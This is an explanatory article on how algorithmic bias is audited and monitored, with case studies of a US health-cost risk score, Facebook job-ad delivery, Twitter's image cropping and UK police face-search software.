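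The people a model is used on also change. Suppose a skin-cancer model misclassifies 5% of photographs from clinic cameras and 20% of photographs from phones. At first, phones supply 10% of each group's photographs, so the error rate is 6.5% for both group A and group B. Then the clinic that serves most of group B closes, and phones supply 60% of that group's photographs. The error rate for group B rises to 14%, although nobody has changed the model.

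The model is also only one step in a decision. Staff decide whom to run it on, what score threshold to use, and whether to act on the result. A police force whose face search is equally accurate for every ethnic group can still treat groups unequally by searching for members of one group more often.

### Testing from outside

Anyone who can submit an application or a question can run a paired test. Researchers who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies tested each company's whole hiring process, including any recruiter who overruled the software. The result of the whole process is what matters to applicants, but this kind of test can't separate the software's bias from the recruiter's. It also covers only the attributes the researchers chose to vary.

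Audits of advertising platforms need a different design, because an outsider can't change a user's sex and show that user the same page again. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann instead varied the ad, buying pairs of ads for jobs with similar requirements. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more of them are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, a skew that differences in qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

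Researchers can also simulate users. They create accounts, have software browse with them in set ways, and compare what the platform recommends to each account. This gives them control over each account's history, but fake accounts may not behave like people, and the platform may detect and delete them.

Donated data are records that users share of what a platform showed them. The Markup, a US news organisation, paid a panel of Facebook users to install software that recorded their feeds. The data reflect real use, but people who agree to share them may differ from other users, and their feeds contain posts by friends who never agreed. Such projects also depend on the platform's tolerance. In 2021 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended a study of volunteers' Instagram feeds, citing pressure from Facebook.

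Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed researchers to apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society, which include discrimination. The Act also requires these platforms to let researchers use publicly accessible data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access.

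None of this covers a hiring tool or a hospital's risk score. The AI Act gives authorities, but not independent researchers, access to documentation for high-risk systems. People in the EU can request their personal data from any company and pass it to an auditor, but the auditor needs many volunteers to make a comparison. In the US, websites can ban researchers who create fake accounts to test for discrimination, but a federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service in this way is not in itself a computer crime.

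### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Paired tests would miss some biases, however many were run. One example is the bias in healthcare algorithms that treat a patient's future cost as a measure of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records from a large academic hospital to examine one such algorithm that was in use across the US.

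The hospital used the algorithm's risk score to choose patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th for a place. The records covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015 and included their self-reported race, which the algorithm did not use.

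With R for the risk score, C for a patient's actual cost and H for a measure of health, the researchers could make two checks:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Whatever their race, patients with the same score should have the same average costs in the first and be equally ill in the second.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
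| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients at the cutoff for automatic entry had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed this, because the two groups had nearly equal costs at the same score. Because they received less care, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and predicting costs more accurately would have preserved this difference.

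A paired test would not have found the bias either, because race was not an input and two records that differed only in race would have received the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know what the algorithm predicted and to have medical records that showed how ill the patients were.

The researchers estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They repeatedly swapped a white patient above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

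*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The researchers did test better targets, but the effect was smaller. They trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu's main argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the increase, is that audits should record who chose a system's target, which alternatives they considered and why the target represents the real goal.

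The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients at each score level who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

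*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a later attempt to automate the choice of target. AEquity used data from 1,024 patients to compare the same three targets and identify the least biased. This could save an auditor from collecting a large dataset, but someone still has to suspect that the target is biased, propose alternatives and obtain data on the patients' race.

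### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them query a system. "White-box" access lets them inspect and retrain the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access gives them material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

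They argue that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors who can only query a system also can't tell whether an output comes from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the problem. For example, a company that expects auditors to swap the names on CVs could delete all names before the model processes them. The model would then pass every name-swapping test but could still discriminate by postcode.

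*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that audits need at least black-box access, because querying a system gives evidence of how it behaves, while documents describe what its developer intended. The argument holds only if auditors query the version people actually use, since a company could give them a test copy with different settings. The paper accepts that some audits may need stronger access.

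Journalists have further reasons to prefer evidence they gather themselves. A company that grants access can choose which records to share, set conditions on publication and withdraw its cooperation. Its data can also be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academic researchers left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher had noticed the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published.

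The health algorithm case supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access. The decisive evidence was the algorithm's target and the patients' records, so the researchers did not need the model's internal weights. White-box access is probably more useful for finding rare inputs that make a model fail badly. For decisions about people, an auditor will often learn more from records of who was selected and what happened to them. The auditor could still check those records by submitting a few hundred applications to the live system and comparing its decisions with those in the company's logs.

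### Monitoring error rates over time

An organisation with its own records can calculate error rates for each group every month. But healthcare has no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use is biased, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*.

A simple method is to set an alarm for unusually high error rates, but it usually takes longer to detect the same rise in errors in a small group than in a large one. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in every group, and the hospital investigates whenever a group's monthly miss rate is more than three standard errors above that. Then an update to the scanners doubles the true miss rate to 20% in every group. In a group with 400 cancers a month, the alarm is almost certain to go off in the first month. In a group with 40, it has a 27% chance of going off each month, so the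 average wait is nearly four months. In a group with ten, the average wait is about eight months.

Combining several months of data makes it easier to detect a small increase, but the hospital also has to wait for the outcomes, since a missed cancer may not be discovered until much later. Alarms cover only the groups someone chose to monitor. To look for other groups, the hospital could run a slice-discovery program on each month's errors and test the worst subgroups on the next month's data.

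Monitoring can miss errors completely when a system's decisions determine which outcomes become known. A lender that wrongly rejects reliable applicants from one group has no repayment records to reveal the mistake. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see how many repay. This would cost money, but data on the loans it already approves can't provide that information. A comparable experiment would often be unacceptable in medicine or policing.

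### Incident reports and a public contest

People who use a system, or suffer from its mistakes, may notice a bias that nobody was monitoring for. Incident databases collect such cases, often from secondhand reports. For example, an entry in the AI Incident Database on UK police face searches reproduces a press article about a laboratory's findings. These databases can't show how common a bias is, because most people who receive a biased decision have nothing to compare it with.

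Twitter's image cropping was easier for users to check. The site used a model to choose which part of a large picture to display. In 2020, users posted examples in which it seemed to select white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers then tested pairs of faces and found that the model selected white people and women modestly more often. The company largely stopped cropping pictures automatically.

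In the summer of 2021 Twitter published the model's code and offered cash prizes, including $3,500 for first place, to people who could find other harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by generating artificial faces and altering them gradually to see what raised the model's score. Scores tended to be higher for faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that the model disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

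The entrants had to discover biases themselves, because Twitter had not told them which ones to look for. The contest took about a week and cost little in prizes. Such contests belong to the small category of harm-discovery tools that Ojewale and colleagues identified. They require a company willing to release its model, and entrants look for what interests them, so they can miss a bias that takes specialist knowledge to find. Cropping was also unusually easy to investigate, because anyone could see the result. A contest for a hospital's risk score would have to give strangers access to medical records.

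### How a laboratory tested the UK police's face search

UK police forces can compare a photograph of an unknown person with about 19 million pictures taken in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office added face search in 2013, upgraded it in 2021 and commissioned an independent test in winter 2023.

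The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test of the software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, who stated their own ethnicity and gender. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match was therefore false.

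The software gives every match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. An auditor who looked only at this result would have found practically no difference between groups. The bias appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database:

| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, white men | False match, white women | False match, Black men | False match, Black women |
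|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These errors mainly affect other people in the database. A search for a Black woman who isn't in it will usually return other Black women, who could then become suspects.

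At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the false matches for white women came from photographs of one person. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be chance. Many more Black women would face false matches at a threshold of 0.70, where the ratio is only about five but the gap is 57 percentage points instead of ten.

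A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false matches in this test, but it created a different disparity. At that threshold, the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Police searches are also harder than the test because they often use a poor-quality still from a security camera and cover about a hundred times as many pictures.

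Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The drop doesn't measure how many correct identifications the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false.

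The Home Office and the council refused to say what threshold the police now use. But the Home Office wrote that at the police's setting the software returns the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and the bias was clear at those thresholds.

There had been earlier signs. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups, and versions before the 2021 upgrade had similar problems. Officials therefore had evidence of bias within about a year of the upgrade, but the Home Office published the laboratory's findings only on 4 December 2025. Even the data protection regulator had heard about the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology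 report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office.)

Live face recognition scans people as they pass a camera. Essex Police paused its deployments in response to possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

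The Home Office says in its defence that trained staff check every match and that officers must find other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these safeguards. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds that the inspectors still found a bias against ethnic minorities in the algorithm. The Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run without significant differences between groups. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also sets out plans for an independent watchdog.

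A better algorithm would not change the mix of people the police search for, and the laboratory estimated that this mix can affect which groups appear among the false matches more than the algorithm's own bias does. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when every group was searched for equally often, but 9% when the searches followed the pattern of arrests.

In South Wales, the campaign group Big Brother Watch used a freedom of information request to find out whom officers scan with a phone app that uses different software. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of the 271 people scanned in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The arrest figure is a debatable comparison, because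 it includes any bias officers have towards arresting ethnic minority people.
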